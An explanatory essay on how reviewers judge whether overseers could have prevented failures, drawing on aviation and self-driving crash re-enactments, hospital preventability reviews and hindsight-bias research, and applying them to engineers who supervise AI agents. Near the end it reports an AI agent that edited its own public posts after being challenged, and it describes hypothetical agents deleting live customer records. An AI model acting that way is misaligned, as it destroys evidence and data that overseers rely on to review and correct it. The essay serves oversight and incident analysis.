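In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated whether the aircraft could have reached a runway instead.

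In April 2009, investigators programmed simulators in Toulouse with the accident flight's weight, wind and temperature. Pilots flew the same path up to the loss of thrust and then tried to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. They made 20 attempts in an engineering simulator, and investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions.

| Runway | Usable attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
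|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The pilots who landed had all turned towards the airport as soon as they lost thrust. A real crew first has to work out what has happened and choose where to go. Investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in one attempt to reach runway 13, and the pilot did not reach it.

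The delay was realistic. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the emergency checklist five seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, because he didn't know how badly the birds had damaged them. About a minute after the strike, the captain told air traffic control that they might end up in the river.

A single failed attempt is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The conclusion is more convincing given that the accident aircraft fell from 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds, within about a minute of the strike, and that some pilots had failed even without a delay. Repeating the test with delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds would have shown roughly how long the crew had before a return became impossible.

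The eight successes amount to a 53% success rate, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 79%, even for pilots who turned at once. The rate also can't be applied directly to the captain, because these pilots had an advantage over him. The NTSB notes that they were "fully briefed" beforehand, so they knew that both engines would fail and didn't have to spend time finding out whether the engines would restart.

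Some public discussion missed this distinction. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that, according to the tests, the captain could have made it back safely. The article also quoted Airbus, which called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but thought the pilots had made the right decision. Both statements can be true, because a pilot who knew everything immediately might have reached the runway, but the captain had to choose before he knew whether he could.

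He also had to consider what would happen if he was wrong. A turn towards LaGuardia, which he called "an irrevocable choice", would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. A re-enactment that counts only successful landings leaves out the harm that failed ones would have caused. Reviewers of an agent failure can make the same mistake if they criticise an engineer for not trying a risky repair that would have worked about half the time.

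Investigators also re-enacted the water landing. Pilots tried to touch down at a descent angle of half a degree, as the aircraft's certification assumed. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The captain's was 3.4 degrees, so other pilots did about as well as he had. In the remaining attempt, an Airbus test pilot used a special technique and managed 0.2 degrees. The exercise was close to a substitution test with measurements, and it suggests that the certification target was too demanding for ordinary pilots.

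### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the last six seconds went as follows.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
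| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, 243 feet from the crash site |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began steering left |

The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarded her previous movements each time, so it never predicted her path. Even after it detected the emergency, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system would not brake hard to soften the impact, and the design relied on the operator instead.

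The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Investigators also used video of her face to time her gaze. Without these records, they might have had to rely on her account or guess.

To work out what an attentive driver could have done, investigators visited the road at night, checked the sight lines and ran braking tests at the scene. They didn't assume a driver would have seen the pedestrian as early as the sensors did, because 5.6 seconds before impact the car was still in the curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. Once the road straightened, the pedestrian would have been in normal view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would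 have stopped in time. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, compared with about one second for the actual operator.

The 1.9-second limit on how long the driver could wait before braking is probably too strict. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and investigators seem to have subtracted roughly this amount from the 3.9 seconds before impact. However, a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. Based on the report's figures for speed and braking, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so a driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking. This strengthens the conclusion that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash.

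The NTSB also investigated why the operator was inattentive. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including an unbroken 26.5 seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. The report treats this both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

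Uber had reason to expect the problem and the means to detect it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had more to do, including occasional tablet work that required looking away from the road.

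In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

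The re-enactment shows that an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but other changes might have done so too, so it does not justify that ranking by itself. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, sent a standard Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. Uber had switched that system off during its tests, partly to prevent radar interference. A second operator might also have noticed the pedestrian or the first operator's phone.

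The probabilities that different safeguards would have prevented the same crash therefore don't have to add up to 1. For example, an attentive operator might have prevented it with probability 0.9, and automatic braking with probability 0.8. An investigator who tests only the operator will find only the operator's contribution. The NTSB avoided this mistake by examining the company as well, although someone who read only the "probable cause" could still miss its findings about the company.

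### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In the first two cases, investigators chose a standard after the accident. For the 737 MAX, the manufacturer had chosen one years before the two accidents that tested it.

The aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

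Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted activation and immediately correct it. ThePrint reported that this meant one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Test pilots are usually better prepared than airline crews, so Boeing should have treated that result as a serious warning about its assumption.

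Boeing's simulator tests for the safety assessment left out much of what a crew would experience. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), engineers moved the tail directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor. Pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but they didn't experience the other effects of a bad sensor.

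On the real flights, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, which normally warns of a stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, which set off further alerts. Any of these could lead a crew to a different checklist. Crews on three flights faced this combination, and one of those flights landed safely. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

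The third flight used the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The aircraft had the same fault on both days but a different crew, so the two flights can be compared unusually closely. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes both. The captain of the earlier flight had discussed recent repairs with an engineer, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and the crew flew on by hand. According to ThePrint, they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

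The crew's delay of 220 seconds was 55 times the assumed four seconds. If response times had followed a log-normal distribution with a median of four seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.77, the largest average in the nuclear simulator experiments, a delay of more than ten seconds would have happened about 12% of the time, and one of 220 seconds or more about once in ten million cases. So the crew must have spent most of the time understanding the problem, rather than being slow to carry out a familiar response. Boeing had assumed that understanding the problem would take one second.

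The next day's crew had less help. KNKT found no sign on the cockpit recording that they had discussed the earlier faults. The previous captain had reported the speed and altitude warnings, but not the shaking column or the switches he used to regain control. After the accident crew reported a flight control problem, air traffic controllers gave them eight heading changes. For several minutes, the captain kept correcting the aircraft after each push. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed, and the first officer corrected too little.

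The safe landing shows that a crew could stop the failure, but not that the accident crew should have. The two crews received the same indications from the aircraft but different information from other people. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the oversight chain failed in another way. The crew discussed the correct switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. The aircraft remained out of balance, so they still had to pull hard to keep it level. The data suggest that the switches were later back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again shortly before impact.

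These flights also show that the time available can depend on what the operator does. On the Lion Air accident flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain's corrections kept postponing the loss of control. An engineer who pauses an agent's deletions several times without finding the cause may similarly gain time. A single fixed deadline, such as the backup in the database case, would misrepresent how much time the operator had in such a failure.

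In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft, develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures, then write those methods into its certification rules. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. A company repeats Boeing's simplification if it tests its engineers with one clear message about one rogue agent when the real failure would also set off 30 other alerts.

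### Reference operators

Investigators can't always put several pilots in a simulator, and regulators have to judge thousands of possible accidents before any of them happens. Both can instead use a reference operator, a hypothetical person with a defined standard of performance. An accident counts as avoidable if the reference operator would have avoided it. In road safety, the reference operator's performance is usually defined by a few equations.

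UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate the accidents an automated system should prevent from those it need not. The regulation applies them to three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or a car ahead suddenly brakes.

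In one of the models, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking force then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the force of gravity. If this driver would avoid the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. The modelled driver never looks away or freezes, and responds faster than people in the takeover experiments, who typically needed a few seconds to take control from an automated car.

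Even so, the models may not represent good drivers very well. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both models to 38 near-crashes that cameras and sensors had recorded in ordinary American cars. In each case, another car had cut in and the real driver had avoided a crash. The models behaved rather differently from those drivers. One generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three of the events.

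The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it includes only events that ended without a crash. A real driver who avoids a crash nine times out of ten would also do worse than a sample in which every driver avoided one. Including actual crashes, some of which the models might have avoided, would be fairer. But late braking is still a problem in a benchmark, because it classifies some avoidable crashes as unavoidable and so sets too lenient a standard for the automated system.

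GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for newer UN guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept rather than a single formula. Manufacturers would explain how they had applied the concept, and no method would count as better by default. This would make the standard easier to adapt to new situations, but two manufacturers could more easily reach different verdicts on the same crash.

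Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a more demanding model called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, Eyes ON conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes it as a driver who is always sober and watching the danger. The paper acknowledges that no human population drives like this, since everybody looks away sometimes.

NIEON has no single reaction time. Waymo fitted a straight line to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

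$$T_{\text{response}} = a + b \times T_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The ramp-up time measures how long a surprising event takes to unfold, so a car that swerves suddenly gets a faster response than one that drifts slowly across a line. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering *a*, which has a similar effect to choosing a faster group of drivers. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with other vehicles. The paper does not publish the values of *a* and *b*, so outsiders cannot reproduce the benchmark from it.

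The NIEON model has another advantage over real people, because Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever turns out best. A human driver has to pick one before knowing the result, as the captain of Flight 1549 did.

Waymo tested NIEON on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In the role of the driver responding to someone else's error, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. This makes it a strong target for an automated system, and Waymo requires its own system to do at least as well in each group of test scenarios. But it would be a harsh standard for blaming people, because most of that risk would count as preventable even though no real driver could be as consistently attentive as the model.

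### One crash, several verdicts

The Tempe crash shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour as it came out of the curve. A driver with the Regulation 157 reaction time and braking would need about 177 feet to stop, and 243 feet were available. (The regulation's models are for motorway traffic, not pedestrians, so this only borrows their numbers.)

| Who is in the driver's seat | When they see the pedestrian | Result |
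|---|---|---|
| Somebody who notices her as early as the sensors do | 5.6 seconds before impact | Stops easily |
| An attentive driver with the Regulation 157 reaction time | 3.9 seconds | Stops about 66 feet short |
| The same driver, after a two-second look at the tablet | 1.9 seconds | Hits her |
| The actual operator | About 1 second | Hit her |

The driver in the third row does nothing that Uber had forbidden. A glance away from the road that began as the car left the curve and lasted more than about a second would have left too little time to stop. So although an attentive operator would have stopped, a conscientious one might not have.

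Investigators can use an ideal operator, who notices everything and reacts at once, to set a clear upper limit on human performance. If even this operator would have failed, they can stop examining what the person did and turn to the design. It is also reasonable to hold a machine to a standard that no human meets. But the ideal operator succeeds so often that investigators learn little from its success about what anyone should have done.

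A typical operator is a fairer comparison for judging an individual, but someone has to choose which group that operator should be typical of. The NTSB compared the Uber operator with an attentive driver, as her job required her to be, but it also found that people are bad at that job. After months of watching a car that nearly always drove correctly, a typical person might have done much worse than a typical driver. Uber could have measured this from its own recordings of other operators.

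The actual operator can still serve as a standard even though she failed, because a forecast made before that night would have had to consider all the moments at which a pedestrian might have appeared. She was looking down for nearly a third of the trip, so she had roughly a two in three chance of having her eyes up at a random moment. The chance that she would have stopped in time was probably lower, because she might not have been concentrating even when her eyes were up.

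Investigators should report the result for each standard they can test and say which one they used to reach a verdict. Ideally, they should choose that standard before the re-run, because reviewers who know the outcome may drift towards a more demanding one.

### Re-running a software agent

Accidents involving software agents are in some ways much easier to re-enact than aircraft accidents. If the database company kept complete records, it could rebuild the database as it stood at the first alert and show an engineer the same messages at the same times. It wouldn't have to estimate conditions such as the wind, as flight investigators do. It could also repeat the re-enactment hundreds of times, whereas the Flight 1549 investigators had 15 usable attempts to reach a runway.

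The recording stops being accurate as soon as the new engineer does something the original one didn't. If the original engineer slept through the alert and the new one sends the agent a question, the log can't show how the agent would have replied. The company then has to run the agent live, and the agent may not behave as it did before. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the same random numbers, small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can change the result. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and other services the agent used may have changed.

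The company can deal with some of this by repeating the live part. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to stop after 12 minutes, and it stops at once in 80 of 100 re-runs but finishes its current batch of deletions in the other 20. Reviewers can then estimate how likely each outcome was, whereas a single re-run would have shown them only one, possibly the less common one. For the part before the engineer steps in, playing back the recording is better because a live agent might never make the original mistake.

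Waymo has used the same approach in reverse, simulating what would have happened if a trained operator had not taken over from the automated car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes every contact that these simulations predicted. A company could do the same whenever an engineer halts an agent, by letting a copy continue in an isolated environment. The company would then know which interventions prevented harm and which interrupted harmless work.

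Rerunning the agent's part of an accident doesn't provide more engineers to test. Anyone invited to a re-enactment also knows that something is about to go wrong. The pilots who re-enacted Flight 1549 in simulators had the same advantage, which investigators tried to remove by adding a 35-second delay. A company could add a similar delay, but it would have to guess the length. Running an automated monitor over the old records avoids forewarning, but it tests only whether the monitor would have raised an alarm.

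The re-enactment would work better as a planted test. The company could change the names and details, then present the failure to engineers during normal shifts over several months, mixed with replays of nights when the same alert was harmless.

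## Expert judgements of preventability and the effect of hindsight

Re-enactments are expensive, so most reviews rely on experts to read the file and judge whether somebody could have prevented the outcome. Hospitals have used such judgements for decades. Medical researchers have measured how often two experts agree about the same file, and how much knowing the outcome changes their judgement.

### Three answers from the same 111 deaths

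In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined what such figures mean in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). Doctors wrote 383 reviews of the records of 111 patients who had died in seven hospitals for US military veterans. In each review, they rated on a five-point scale whether better care would have prevented the death, then estimated the patient's chance of surviving with optimal care.

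*Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a trade press summary, reports that the reviewers rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for differences between reviewers and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients another three months or more in good cognitive health.

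Leape (2001), a member of the Institute of Medicine committee on the quality of care, attacked the study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* Leape objected that 6% of 111 is only about seven patients and that just 62 of the deaths had more than one review, but also noted that 6% is close to the 8% in an earlier study behind the Institute's estimate. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether an error counts if the patient would have died soon anyway than about what reviewers had found in the files. Leape called it ethically indefensible to discount such errors, and argued that finding their causes protects future patients regardless of how long the patient who died would have lived.

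Reviewers of agent failures can face the same choice. Suppose another faulty job was due to delete the same customer records a day later. An engineer who stopped the agent would have kept the records for only one more day. Reviewers should count that as a success if they want to know whether the alert works, but not if they want to know what the customers lost through the engineer's mistake.

### How disagreement changes the count

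The adjustment for differences between reviewers can greatly lower the share of deaths judged preventable. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed the 111 American deaths together with 191 from England and Wales. In each country, about 9% of the individual reviews rated a death as probably or definitely preventable. When the researchers estimated what an average reviewer would have concluded about each death, the share fell below 1%.

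To see why, imagine 100 deaths, each of which the average reviewer would give a 20% chance of having been preventable, though one in ten reviewers would put it above 50%. If deaths rated above 50% count as preventable, about ten will count when one reviewer reads each file, but none will when many reviewers read every file and the hospital averages their ratings. The British ratings narrowed in a similar way when the researchers removed the inconsistency between reviews. The middle half of the ratings ran from 3% to 28% before the correction and from 7% to 18% after it, while the median hardly changed.

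Averaging can also raise the count. If the average reviewer gave each death a 60% chance, some individual ratings would fall below 50%, so averaging would raise the count to 100. Overseers may well be able to prevent a larger share of agent failures than doctors can of deaths, so a company can't assume its own count is too high.

Counting only the cases rated above 50% also discards information. If 100 failures each had a 20% chance of being stopped by a better overseer, that overseer would have prevented about 20 of them, but reviewers would classify none of them as preventable. The average rating in the British data was 17.5%. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn strongly against using the ratings to infer that better care could have saved more than one patient in six. A higher rating may well indicate a more preventable death, but nobody has shown that a rating of 20% corresponds to a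 real chance of 20%.

### How often two reviewers agree

The largest study in England is *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015). The researchers sampled 100 deaths from each of 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They trained 67 experienced doctors, gave them a structured form and sent them to trusts where they had no connections. The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6%, more likely than not to have been avoidable. They called only four "definitely avoidable", but saw at least slight evidence of avoidability in 339, or 10%.

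Two doctors independently reviewed 486 of the deaths, and the researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hogan and colleagues found a kappa of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.66.

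Correcting for chance matters when most answers are the same. Suppose two reviewers each judge 3.6% of deaths avoidable. Even if they chose those deaths at random, they would agree on 93% of cases, because both would call nearly every death unavoidable. With a kappa of 0.45, they agree on 96% of cases, but when one calls a death avoidable, the other agrees only 47% of the time. An overseer judged by a single reviewer might therefore have received the opposite verdict from another.

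Agreement tends to be no better in other studies. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, reviewed 23 studies and found kappas from 0.10 to 0.50 for the preventability of deaths. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, five specialists from different fields assessed 36 deaths at an Amsterdam hospital. Their kappa was 0.47 for whether the patient's injuries were survivable, but only 0.30 for whether the death was preventable. This suggests that reviewers of agent failures should also judge separately whether an intervention would have worked and whether the overseer should have managed it. They will probably agree more on whether a stop at minute ten would have saved the records than on whether the engineer should have managed to stop the agent by then.

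The share of deaths judged avoidable in the English study fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Hogan and colleagues list several possible reasons besides better care, including a reworded question, sicker patients and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues. The procedure may also have kept the overall figure low. If a death seemed at all avoidable, reviewers discussed it with a more experienced colleague to weed out false positives, but they had no equivalent check for deaths they had wrongly dismissed.

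### What more reviewers can correct

When reviewers give ratings on a scale, researchers often report reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. For a single review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found a reliability of 0.27 in the British data and about 0.23 in the American data. Roughly three quarters of the variation was therefore noise. If $r$ is the reliability of one review, the average of $k$ independent reviews has a reliability of

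$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

because differences between cases remain in the average while independent errors partly cancel out.

| Reviewers per case | Reliability if one review has 0.25 | Reliability if one review has 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The second column shows why the 2016 paper calls for 12 reviews before anyone decides whether a particular death was preventable. The third is consistent with Hogan and colleagues' remark that high reliability takes at least five reviews. The 2019 review starts from a kappa of 0.35 and recommends 8 to 17 reviews for decisions such as imposing sanctions. Few companies will find that many qualified reviewers for one incident. Estimating an average over many incidents takes fewer reviews per case, because the errors also cancel out between cases.

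The reviewers have to work separately. Hofer and colleagues reported in 2000 that discussion between reviewers did not make their judgements of hospital care more reliable. When five reviewers talk until they agree, the result is closer to one opinion than to five separate ones.

Adding reviewers does not remove an error they all share. If knowing the outcome raises every reviewer's estimate by ten points, the average of 12 estimates will be ten points too high.

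### The effect of knowing the outcome

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established hindsight bias as a field of research. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been.

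In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution from early defeats. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome. A reviewer who knows that an agent deleted live records may similarly pick one alert out of forty and think it was the obvious warning.

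Fischhoff acknowledges that people can reasonably learn from an outcome. A reviewer who finds out that the records were live learns what the agent was really doing. But the engineer did not have that information, so it should not change the reviewer's estimate of what the engineer could have understood.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the main tests, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. These attempts leave the size of the bias in short historical puzzles uncertain.

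The evidence from professionals judging work in their own field is more consistent and closer to an incident review. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and randomly divided the originals and second versions into two sets for different reviewers. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

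This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how things turned out. Suppose that, in the database case, someone finds a forgotten spare copy of the customer records the next morning. The engineer still slept through the same alert, but the anaesthetists' results suggest that reviewers would be much more forgiving.

Newer experiments have found similar results. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors graded diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, with 5 or below meaning insufficient. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 emergency and family doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in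 three of four cases. The exception was a case written to show excellent care. Outcomes may therefore affect ratings most when the quality of the work is debatable, as it usually is when reviewers disagree about an overseer.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome, but this barely works. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students told to answer as if they did not know the outcome still raised its probability by 9.2 points, compared with the original 10.8. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the same instruction in a case about whether a city should have paid somebody to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Of participants who did not know the outcome, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and 56% still did when warned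 about hindsight.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers has better support. The replications of Fischhoff's work disagree, but in all three experiments with doctors, the doctors tended to rate the same care lower when they believed it had ended worse. A company can end the file at the first alert and ask reviewers what they would do next. But reviewers who receive an incident file will guess that something went wrong. Medical studies of deaths can't avoid this problem, because the reviewers know that every patient died.

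Mixing in cases that ended well makes guessing the ending less useful to reviewers. No experiment described here tests whether this reduces the bias, but it also reveals the reviewers' false-alarm rate. Suppose that, with the endings removed, reviewers want the engineer to halt the agent in 80% of the failures and in 60% of the harmless jobs. An engineer who met their standard would stop most of the harmless jobs, so it would be unfair to say that the engineer should have caught 80% of the failures.

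Companies should also record what people knew at each moment, because learning the outcome changes what people remember. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. An engineer who says afterwards that the alert "looked odd" may be sincere but mistaken, and may also be accepting blame for not acting on a suspicion they never had.

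Many British hospitals now use Structured Judgement Review. According to *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, this method grew out of the one Hogan used and divides a hospital stay into defined periods. This encourages reviewers to judge each period separately. But they can still see how the stay ended, so dividing the file probably reduces the effect of hindsight less than removing the ending would.

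In the substitution test, managers ask whether comparable colleagues would have acted in the same way. This sets the standard at a competent person rather than an ideal one, which the medical studies mostly fail to do. Hayward and Hofer asked about optimal care, and according to the 2019 review, the methods it covered did not consider human or environmental factors. But a manager who only imagines how colleagues would respond is still exposed to hindsight. In his third experiment, Fischhoff asked students to guess how other students had answered without knowing the outcome. In their guesses, students who had been told the supposed outcome gave it a probability 8.7 percentage points higher than those who had not.

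Managers should therefore describe the case to real colleagues without revealing how it ended. Asking ten colleagues gives only a rough estimate. If six say they would have halted the agent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such colleagues who would say the same runs from 26% to 88%. People may also be more careful when considering a hypothetical case than at work, much as Yan's participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. An unannounced test planted in their normal work avoids that problem but takes longer to arrange.

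### Whether reviewers should ask the question at all

Some safety researchers would stop asking whether people could have prevented a failure, rather than try to judge it more accurately. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, argues that saying what people could have done does not explain what they did, and that investigators should find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. Erik Hollnagel, in *Safety-I and Safety-II*, adds that the everyday adjustments behind a failure are usually the same ones that make work succeed. The database engineer may have learned to leave routine alerts until later because this had worked every week for a year. A reviewer who writes only that the engineer "could have opened the log" will miss that history, which is also why the next engineer will probably do the same.

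The medical evidence gives these critics some support. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, question whether case reviews can establish that any one death was avoidable. Even a perfect randomised experiment usually gives only a range for the probability that a particular death was avoidable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues call estimating afterwards whether a death was avoidable "a hubristic endeavour". They would ask reviewers only how good the care was, and use the answers to compare hospitals over time.

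That change would not remove hindsight. The anaesthetists in Caplan's study were rating the quality of care, and the outcome still changed their ratings by about 30 points. Studying the system instead of the person does not help either if the designers know what went wrong. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper prefers that approach but warns that hindsight can make people overestimate how noticeable the crucial information would have been. A designer who moves the missed alert to the top of the screen may be as overconfident as a manager who blames the engineer for missing it.

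Some decisions still require a counterfactual. A court that awards compensation for negligence usually has to decide whether the harm would have happened anyway. A company choosing between a second engineer and a clearer alert has to estimate how many failures each would have stopped. This part of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dekker accepts that asking what could have gone differently can help to find countermeasures.

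The harder disagreement is over whether to judge individuals. Not asking whether the engineer could have stopped the agent may protect the engineer from an unfair verdict. It may also protect the company, which can keep presenting the engineer as a safeguard without learning that almost nobody in that job would have succeeded. The question therefore seems worth asking, but the engineer's job should not depend on the opinion of one or two reviewers who know the outcome. If 12 colleagues read the file with the outcome removed and only three would have halted the agent, the company has good reason to change the alert but very little reason to discipline the engineer.

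## Reviews of AI agent incidents in 2026

Even careful reviewers will judge a case badly if the file leaves out what the engineer saw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) names three kinds of information that help explain an agent's failure: logs of its activity, system documentation, and details of the tools it used. Investigators can use these to work out what the agent did and sometimes why, but they will learn much less about the person who was supposed to stop it.

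To estimate whether an overseer could have prevented a failure, investigators also need an exact copy of the alert and a record of when it appeared and who received it. They need to know what else that person had to deal with, what the person had the authority to stop and how long a stop would have taken. The person's reasons for responding as they did should come from a note made at the time, not from memory.

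Agents should not be able to alter this evidence. In one of the incidents below, an agent edited its own public posts after someone challenged it. The law firm Lowenstein advises organisations to consider whether agents need write access to systems that may later become evidence. Restricting this access also protects overseers, because a reviewer may conclude that an attentive engineer ignored an alert that an agent had deleted.

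Both incidents described here happened in July 2026, while staff were testing how well AI models could hack. The testers had switched off some safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. But the organisations involved published unusually detailed accounts, so readers can follow the oversight chain through a real failure.

### The signals that reached OpenAI's staff

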